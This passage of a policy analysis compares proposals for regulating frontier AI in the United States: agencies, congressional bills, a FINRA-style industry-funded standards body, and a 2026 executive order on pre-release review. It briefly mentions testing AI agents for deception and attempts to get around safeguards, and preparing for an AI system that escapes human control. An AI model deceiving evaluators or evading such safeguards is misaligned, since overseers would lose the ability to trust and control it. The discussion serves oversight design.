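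In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares its title with OpenAI's paper, Khan (2026) concludes that such an evaluation is "not really a gate". She compares it to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure requirement attached. She thinks this is workable for most risks but not for the worst ones, because neither disclosure nor later liability can undo a catastrophe. The deadline adds to the problem, since the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan would either fund CAISI to match its workload or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She also credits OpenAI's design with not placing any single official between a company and publication.

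Khan also questions the reliance on private assessors. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify outside organisations, which would periodically assess the largest developers. Governments usually adopt such schemes when they have too many assessments to handle themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. She suggests government staff could do the work sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. Those staff would still have to come largely from the companies, so she wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods, which OpenAI does not mention.

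The two companies also disagree about state law. OpenAI wants Congress to override state rules on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law matches or exceeds the strongest measures in its own framework, and even then would limit the override to functions that Congress has expressly taken over. Khan warns that if Congress acts too early, the state laws will be gone before the federal replacement can work, because Congress can cancel them in a day, while CAISI may need years to develop tests for loss of control or for AI that improves itself.

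OpenAI does agree with Anthropic that a body with technical expertise should be used. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the company wants civilian scientists at CAISI to oversee frontier safety, whereas the White House put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks. But under OpenAI's plan, CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official, so it would remain inside a department.

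### A commission, and the example of nuclear power

Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, prefers a new body, the AI Regulatory Commission. It would have five members, including a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view than a single administrator. He would also like it to be independent, to reduce political pressure, but he doubts that Congress can lawfully make it so.

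The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write binding rules and impose civil penalties. Courts could review the rules and penalties. The commission could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in public and classified versions. Sunstein calls his notes tentative and leaves two of the largest questions open: whether the commission should license AI companies and whether those companies should fund it.

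This commission would have far more discretion than Anthropic's agency. It could decide what counted as a danger and change its rules as the technology changed, whereas Anthropic's agency might have to wait for one of four listed violations. That discretion would help the commission respond to unforeseen threats, but it would also give a biased or captured majority more room to abuse its power.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for a regulator like those for nuclear power or energy. The nuclear comparison implies stricter control than the aviation one, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a reactor before anyone builds it and again before anyone runs it. The closest equivalent for AI would be a licence to train a model, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposes. Under that rule, Northgate would have had to apply before January, when nobody knew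 what Alder would be able to do.

Opponents of licensing often reply that this kind of regulation stifled nuclear power. President Trump made this argument in his May 2025 order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. The suspected cause is that the public blames a regulator for an accident but rarely for a power station that nobody builds, so officials always have a reason to ask for another study. Meanwhile, coal plants supplied electricity that reactors might have generated, and pollution from the coal plants killed people. An AI regulator with the same incentive could hold back models that would have helped doctors, or programmers trying to repair insecure software.

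Regulation was only one cause, however. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as demand for electricity slowed and construction costs and interest rates rose. The two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 and entered service in 2023 and 2024, so most of the wait came after the regulator had approved them. But the commission raised the cost of earlier plants, because its rule changes forced builders to alter reactors already under construction.

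For AI, the objection is strongest against a licence that a company must hold before acting, because the regulator can then stop the work by doing nothing. Under the design Anthropic describes, a release goes ahead unless the agency intervenes, so an idle or overloaded agency delays no one. OpenAI's deadline has the same effect. Sunstein would address the incentive directly, by generally requiring the commission to consider costs and benefits when it writes rules. The trade-off remains, because a dangerous model would also go ahead if the agency failed to act.

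Amodei shares some of the critics' worry. Drug regulation is one of his models for AI, but in his essay he complains that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory process, and he calls for faster approvals. He distinguishes the two cases by arguing that regulators are more likely to be too slow with the products of AI, such as medicines, and too lax with AI itself. A sceptic could answer that the drug regulator became slow even though its founders did not intend it to be.

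### Bills in Congress

Congress had considered a federal gatekeeper before Anthropic proposed one. In 2024 five senators introduced a bill for an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which would have worked with companies to keep foreign adversaries from misusing frontier models, according to the Office of Sen. Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill was tougher. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* explains that before deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over any code, training data, weights or other material it requested. The core rule would require them to participate, but would not require the model to pass. Fines for disobeying would start at $1 million a day.

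The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years and that a safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI. The version Obernolte introduced on 23 July relies on outside verifiers and an emergency power, and does not require models to be licensed.

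According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's figure, and sorts developers into tiers. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured over the preceding 36 months. These developers must hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, who reports to the commerce secretary. The verifier may see unredacted records at any time. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.

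The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, which is more than Anthropic's list of remedies clearly allows. A provisional order lasts 45 days, and the company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can continue only if the secretary makes a new one. The company can demand a quick hearing where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

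Northgate shows a gap in this scheme. Its rate of spending would make it a large developer but not a very large one, so it would need a yearly compliance audit but no verifier. Nobody would have a duty to look for the flaw in Alder's filter and refer it to the secretary. Verifiers' standard is also loose. They must judge whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Without a set failure rate like the one aviation engineers work to, two honest verifiers could weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of mass death and reach opposite conclusions.

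The bill does not create an independent regulator, because the decision would rest with a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. But it would constrain that decision by requiring written reasons, time limits, a hearing and court review. It would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That could stop officials from improvising with other laws, although they might still impose the same restriction by citing a different reason.

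The AI Kill Switch Act, which appeared on the same day, would give a similar power to a different department. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a requirement that developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Passing both bills unchanged would create a conflict, because the FRONTIER Act reserves the emergency power for Commerce. July bill text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) takes a third approach and would establish an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The text defines a frontier model by its performance at dangerous tasks, including performance that someone could add by modifying it, rather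 than by a fixed number of training operations.

In September Senate negotiators came closer to what Amodei had asked for. The talks involved John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should hold or who should run the tests, and they had not published a text.

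On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The bill would let states adopt stronger protections, whereas the FRONTIER Act would bar them from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text.

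## An industry-funded regulator under government supervision

Most of the bills in Congress would let a government official stop a dangerous model. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a middle course between a government agency and self-policing. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that AI companies pay most of the cost of a Standards Body, which would test their models under federal supervision. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Within days, reporters learned that the White House was considering a similar plan.

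### How FINRA regulates stockbrokers

FINRA is a not-for-profit corporation. It writes rules for brokerage firms, examines them, registers their staff, and enforces both its own rules and federal securities law (FINRA, 2026). The arrangement goes back to 1938, when Congress allowed securities dealers to form associations that would police their members under SEC supervision. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered as one the following year.

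In practice, most securities firms have to join FINRA, because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association and FINRA is the only one available to most of them. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most or all of its business.

Members fund FINRA through fees that depend mainly on their income, number of registered staff and trading volume. They also pay fines, but FINRA reports separately each year on how it spends that money. A regulator that relied on fines to pay salaries would have a financial reason to look for violations.

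FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC usually has to approve them before they take effect. FINRA files each proposed change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment, as it did in a January 2026 notice. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them on its own initiative. A new fee, however, normally takes effect as soon as FINRA files it, although the SEC has 60 days to suspend it. The SEC (2026) published one such filing in May.

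FINRA's examiners can demand records and testimony from any member without a subpoena, because a firm accepts this duty when it joins and can lose its membership if it refuses. If the examiners find a serious violation, FINRA's lawyers may bring a complaint before a FINRA hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC judges the facts for itself and can reduce or cancel the penalty.

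FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members. According to its *Election Notice* (2026), one is the chief executive, ten come from the industry and the rest represent the public. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate contests for small, mid-size and large firms so that the biggest brokers cannot take every seat. According to FINRA, the board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public ones from candidates its nominating committee recommends. Public governors therefore outnumber the industry governors, but neither the public nor the government picks them.

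The public majority goes back to 1996, when the SEC found that NASD had failed to police the Nasdaq stock market, which it then owned, and that Nasdaq's dealers had too much influence over how NASD regulated them. The SEC's order required independent public representation, among other reforms. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). The smallest permitted board would have seven industry governors and five public ones, and the largest would have ten and nine. FINRA argues that it no longer has the old conflict of interest, since NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff rather than governors control enforcement decisions. The audit committee would keep its public majority. If the SEC agrees, anyone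 who models an AI regulator on FINRA will have to choose between a board with more public governors and one with more industry governors.

### The constitutional challenge

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, sued FINRA after FINRA disciplined it, and argued that FINRA was unconstitutional whether a court classified it as private or as part of the government. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, summarises the argument. If FINRA is private, it breaches the private nondelegation doctrine by using government power without enough government oversight. If it is part of the government, it breaches the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers.

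During the lawsuit, FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated a cease-and-desist order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Alpine asked for an injunction. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington gave it a narrow victory, ruling that FINRA could continue the proceeding but could not expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have forced the firm to close its securities business, and a later win at the SEC could not have reversed that. The court did not decide the Appointments Clause question.

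Judge Justin Walker would have gone further, objecting that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings, so FINRA acts alone until the SEC accepts an appeal. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, a law firm's analysis, nonetheless concluded that little would change for FINRA. Alpine took its broader arguments to the Supreme Court. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) defended FINRA as a private corporation in a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation, and the Court declined to hear the case.

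The dispute returned to the Washington appeals court in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, filed a brief asking the court to throw out penalties that the SEC had upheld (WLF, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, 2026). It argued that FINRA's hearing officers enforce federal law and so need a constitutional appointment.

An AI body that only gave advice would avoid most of this trouble, because companies could ignore it. If the body could keep a model off the market, a company could make Alpine's argument. A court might see refusing a single model as less drastic than closing a firm, since the company could keep selling its older models. But a company whose only frontier model failed the review might be in much the same position as Alpine.

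The remedy in *Alpine* is also awkward for pre-release approval. A regulator that wants to expel a broker can wait for the government to review the case while the broker stays in business. But if a model goes on sale during the review of a refusal, the refusal has not prevented anything, and if the model stays off the market, the delay harms the company even when the company is right. A fast government review would reduce both problems, but the supervising agency would need enough technical staff to disagree with the body it supervised. The SEC has such expertise in securities but no comparable experience in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

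### Hassabis's Standards Body

Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July as a personal statement. It would create a body whose board includes "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". Most of its funding would probably have to come from industry, because the body would need to hire people whom AI companies also want and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

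The Standards Body would decide which models count as "Frontier-class" by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update regularly. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act instead use the amount of computing power used in training. A benchmark threshold would cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power, and would exempt start-ups and universities whose models score below it. As with the government's cyber tests, however, a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would qualify, and a developer wanting to avoid review would have a reason to keep the scores down. Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry prestige, which would give some companies a reason to seek higher scores.

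At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests covering cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk abilities. Tests of AI agents could check for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

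Once the review had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy the model in the United States. The rule could apply to foreign and open models as well as American hosted ones. This mandatory stage is much stricter than OpenAI's plan, which lets a developer release a model whatever the evaluators find. In the earlier example, Northgate would submit Alder for review in June. It could still launch Alder in July with the flawed filter during the voluntary stage, but once review became mandatory it would have to fix the filter and pass first.

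If a model's commercial life is 10 to 15 months, a 30-day review would take up about 7 to 10 percent of it. Hassabis does not say what would happen if the body needed longer, or who would judge when the review was ready to become compulsory. A compulsory review would need a statute, like the 1938 law that underlies FINRA's powers.

The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis called for a more "systematic" approach to regulation in an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Federal supervision would be especially important for a slowdown, because rivals who privately agreed to hold back products could face an antitrust suit. A slowdown would also extend the body's influence to model development, whereas its ordinary reviews would begin only when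 a company was preparing a release.

### From Bessent's plan to Clayton's task force

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The plan would create an independent AI regulator that reported to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it. The government's interventions in June had led AI companies to complain that federal decisions were improvised.

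The plan for an AI regulator began at the Treasury. The executive order of 2 June had already given the Treasury secretary a role in its section on deploying frontier models, alongside the secretaries of war and homeland security (Federal Register, 2026). Banks also worry about AI systems that can break into their networks. Bessent's plan would have let both Wall Street and the AI companies help set safety standards. Claims Journal reported that it was unclear which tests the regulator would use, who would pay for it, and what the SEC would do.

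Some people close to the president disliked the general direction. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model that week, David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said that America was "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models.

On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which led to a voluntary framework that the public has still not seen. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. The White House did not announce an AI equivalent of FINRA that summer. FINRA's rules, by contrast, go through public comment, so a small broker can read a proposal and object to it before it takes effect.

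The accord of 29 September relied on the companies to regulate themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation gives nobody the power to enforce it.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who supervised FINRA as head of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as another leader. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

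Bessent's idea remains an option. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported on 8 October that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Congress requires brokers to belong to an association such as FINRA and requires the SEC to supervise it. If the AI body rested only on Clayton's permission, a later official could withdraw that permission, and a company could leave the body without losing the right to sell its models.

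The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Clayton will help run a working group on the accord, and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for AI companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but a warning is weaker than FINRA's power to expel a firm that refuses to answer.

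The review was still under way on 3 December, when *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) urged the task force to prepare for an AI system that escapes human control. Nearly five months after Bessent's plan became public, the government had neither created the regulator nor publicly ruled it out.

### Five design questions

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and two colleagues examined the FINRA idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July. They think such a body could work, but that its design must settle five questions: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

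Independence is difficult because the companies would pay the body that judges them, as borrowers paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis cites FINRA's public majority as a partial safeguard, but warns that public governors may develop conflicts of interest over time. FINRA has asked to end that majority, which makes the safeguard look weaker still. Hassabis promises seats for independent experts but doesn't say how many or who would appoint them. As far as has been reported, Bessent's plan did not settle this either.

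FINRA has never faced national security risks on this scale. Its examiners review brokerage accounts, while an AI evaluator might find that a model can be used as a weapon. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for spies. If it shared too little with the government, officials might first learn about a dangerous ability from an adversary. If it worked too closely with the intelligence agencies, it could become one of them in all but name, without the usual protections. Putting the director of national intelligence in charge of the task force makes this more likely. Hassabis would involve federal agencies and the national laboratories, which gives the government a way to learn what the tests find. He does not explain who could classify a finding or whether a company could still challenge a decision based on secret evidence.

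Foreign governments may hesitate to accept standards from an American body that American companies finance. The public may also distrust a regulator that tests for cyberattacks and pathogens but ignores jobs and privacy. Hassabis hopes his framework will lead to shared international standards, but it gives other countries no role in running the body. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026), the task force planned to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but consultation does not give them a vote. A narrow remit may still be better for a new body, since a regulator that also had to judge each model's effect on employment would need far longer than 30 days.

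Companies now decide which models outsiders may test and on what terms. Hassabis's mandatory testing stage would end that discretion for any frontier model intended for the American market. It would not necessarily give evaluators access to models that a company used only internally. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could examine those models through unredacted records. Industry funding would help the regulator compete for talent, but it would probably still have to hire from the companies it tested.

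Hassabis's proposal is strongest on measurement. Benchmarks lose their value when most models score near the top, so the body would replace them, perhaps every three months at first. Secret tests would make cheating harder. But the Council on Foreign Relations analysis points out that a certificate describes a model on one day, and the model can change between tests. Hassabis asks companies to help fix serious weaknesses found after release, but he doesn't say which updates would require a new review. More fundamentally, no plan can yet draw on a settled science for turning test scores into a judgment that a model is safe enough.

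Nguyen and colleagues would respond by separating three jobs, with different institutions and funding. One institution would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and would take no money from AI companies. Companies would pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already builds common AI benchmarks. Evaluation would be the third job.

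Hassabis would instead have one body, funded mostly by industry, write the test protocols and help carry out the tests. FINRA also writes and enforces rules, but the SEC must approve most of them. A government agency with the same power over the AI body could provide some of the protection that the three authors want from separate funding. It would have to understand the tests well enough to notice when a protocol was too easy, but neither Hassabis's text nor the reports of Bessent's plan show which agency could do that.

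Critics of self-regulation would give industry a smaller role. In *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues that self-regulatory bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants rules that make AI companies decide in the public interest. The three-way split partly meets this criticism because companies would pay for testing equipment while public institutions kept control of the standard.

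The split causes a problem when evaluators find a danger that nobody thought to put in the specification. If they had to wait for another institution to amend the specification, a harmful model could reach the market in the meantime. If they could fail the model anyway, companies would no longer know the standard in advance. An emergency procedure could let evaluators pause a release for a few days while a government supervisor decided, but the supervisor would again need the expertise to make that decision.

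## Direct control by the executive

Under direct executive control, no intermediary such as a self-regulatory organisation stands between the president and the AI companies. In the United States, President Trump set up a voluntary review of new models by executive order in June 2026. The executive also has several older compulsory powers, which Congress wrote with weapons, sanctions and factories in mind, and officials can informally ask a company to wait. A company that declines the voluntary review can still face these compulsory powers and informal requests, so for each power it matters who decides, by what standard, how fast, how publicly and with what appeal.

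### Executive Order 14409

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section gave the departments of the Treasury, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to develop the classified benchmark of cyber skills and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a framework through which developers could volunteer such models for government review.

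The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, decides whether a model is covered. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, but none of them can veto the decision. The threshold for coverage is classified, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

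A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The developer can also help officials choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

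The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public launch usually follows this partner phase, so its delay can be longer than 30 days.

The order sets no standard that a model must meet. It does not specify what happens if a model alarms the reviewers on the thirtieth day, and it gives them no power to forbid the release. The clause withholding authority for mandatory licensing applies only to its own section. A later clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

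The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that suspected reviewers of leaking its secrets or treating a rival more leniently would have to find some other law to sue under.

The benchmark is also narrow. Northgate's imaginary model Alder, which could guide a user through making a pathogen, might score poorly at hacking and never become a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service sees other gaps in a voluntary scheme: major developers might decline to join, the criteria might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the danger. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have to build the tests. Storing sensitive details about the strongest models on federal computer systems also gives hackers a reason to attack those systems.

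### How the administration has carried it out

OpenAI agreed to take part within days. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with national governments, said in London that democratic governments were right to want a big role, as Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then commented on a draft of the framework, according to The Next Web.

The departments finished the framework around the 1 August deadline. Many people in Washington expected to read it, because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. A White House official had already told Axios that an unclassified document was not necessarily one "we are going to broadcast" to everyone.

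The public knows about the framework mainly through people who attended or heard about the meeting of 4 August. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft and some smaller companies also attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model if it is closed (the developer keeps the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". "National security risk" could be broader than the order's cyber benchmark and might bring Alder back into scope, but a company could not tell from the wording alone.

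Officials encouraged the companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This makes the test more realistic, since safeguards are among the last things a developer finishes. It also means the government may not see a dangerous model until the developer's own engineers have used it for months. Several officials from different parts of the administration conduct the review, so no single office is answerable for it.

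During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment that logs every user and limits employees' access. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff would lose some use of their model while the government examines it. If that reading is right, the framework restricts internal use, which Anthropic's proposed remedies do not clearly cover. A full 30-day review would then also slow down a company whose engineers rely on the newest model to build the next one.

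The framework excludes open models, stating that it does not restrict them after release. Smaller companies disagree about whether this helps them. They avoid a review, but Nolan found that some feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. The exclusion also leaves out the downloadable Chinese models that worry US officials most. DeepSeek and Moonshot were never likely to join a voluntary American review, but a check before release would be most useful when an American company plans to release the weights of a powerful model.

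The leading companies have cooperated. Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, while the framework was still in draft. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes closer work between Anthropic and the government on pre-release testing. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability. He called the review productive and voluntary, "but we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The remark suggests that a company that wants good relations with Washington feels it can refuse very little.

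The framework remained secret even after the companies' reluctance ended. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for its publication in September. In mid-October, Conner was still asking whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release, so the answer affects safety work outside the United States.

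### One official for the standard and the verdict

Under the order, the NSA director helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and then decides which models cross it. Mingyan Liu criticised this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that when the same official sets and applies a standard, nobody outside has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. A badly chosen threshold would produce bad designations, and the official reviewing them would have helped choose that threshold.

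Liu would add an outside assessor chosen from the federally funded research and development centres, non-profit laboratories that work under long-term government contracts. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres already have secure buildings and cyber specialists, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from AI companies. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check a cloud service before federal agencies use it. Liu would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners, because nobody can currently check why one company gets a model early and another does not.

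This would improve technical quality with only a modest delay, but it would do less to limit political interference. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already sponsors several of these laboratories. A laboratory could show that a designation was wrong, but it would be reporting that to its main customer.

The director's position offers little protection either. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh as NSA director in April 2025, and the Pentagon did not explain why. An FAA administrator can also lose the job, but the FAA's engineers apply published rules that make an irregular decision visible, whereas the NSA's staff apply a secret test.

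There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A published cyber benchmark would show attackers which skills the government fears, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. Hassabis wants secret tests for much the same reason. These arguments do not justify keeping the review's timetable, the officials in charge or the criteria for trusted partners secret. According to Forlini, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who dislikes regulation, reached a similar conclusion and warned of a system more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had built. Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the job to a civilian agency.

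An executive order is also easy to reverse, and a successor could end this one as quickly as Trump ended Biden's. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* accepts executive measures as a way to clarify the process soon, but calls for legislation that would also bind the next administration.

### Compulsory powers under existing law

Three bodies of law allow the executive to give a company orders instead of invitations. None of them mentions releasing an AI model.

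| Power | Who decides? | By what standard? | How fast? | How publicly? | What appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter to one company | A Commerce Department official | An unacceptable risk of a listed use, such as military or intelligence use in certain countries | On receipt | Often only if the company discloses it | The head of the export bureau, then a court on narrow grounds |
| Emergency economic powers | The president, who can delegate to a department | An unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | As soon as the president declares an emergency and issues an order | The president publishes the declaration | A court, which rarely questions the emergency itself |
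| Defense Production Act | The president, who can delegate to a department | The needs of national defence | Once the company receives an order | Individual orders can stay private | A court, with narrow review |

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system. It normally publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check their products against it. The law can also treat sharing technology within the United States as an export. For example, if an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, this can count as an export to India.

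An "is informed" letter lets the bureau require a licence without changing the published list. A senior official tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use, and the requirement applies immediately. Under some of the rules, the official can give the notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. The company's competitors may receive no letter, even if they sell something similar.

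Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, has received several such notices. In August 2022 the government told it that sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia needed a licence. In April 2025 another notice covered the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The public learned of both notices because Nvidia had to disclose them to its shareholders. Nvidia warned that the second notice would cost it up to $5.5 billion, mostly in chips it could no longer sell as planned. A private AI company has no such duty to disclose, although its customers would notice if a model were withdrawn.

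The 2018 law also covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Several departments jointly identify these technologies and take public comments. Commerce can then impose interim controls, such as by sending a letter to one company, before it has written a full regulation. The export rules also have a separate, temporary category for items not yet on any list. Commerce used this category in January 2020 to control software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, one of the first American export controls aimed at AI software.

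A letter takes effect in a day, but getting a licence can take months. The departments of Defense, State and Energy can all review an application, and the rules allow 90 days to resolve it or refer the dispute to the president, not counting time spent waiting for more information. A company can appeal the letter to the under secretary who runs the bureau that sent it. Congress exempted most of the export system from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to challenge a regulator. Companies can still argue that an official violated the Constitution or went beyond what the export law allows.

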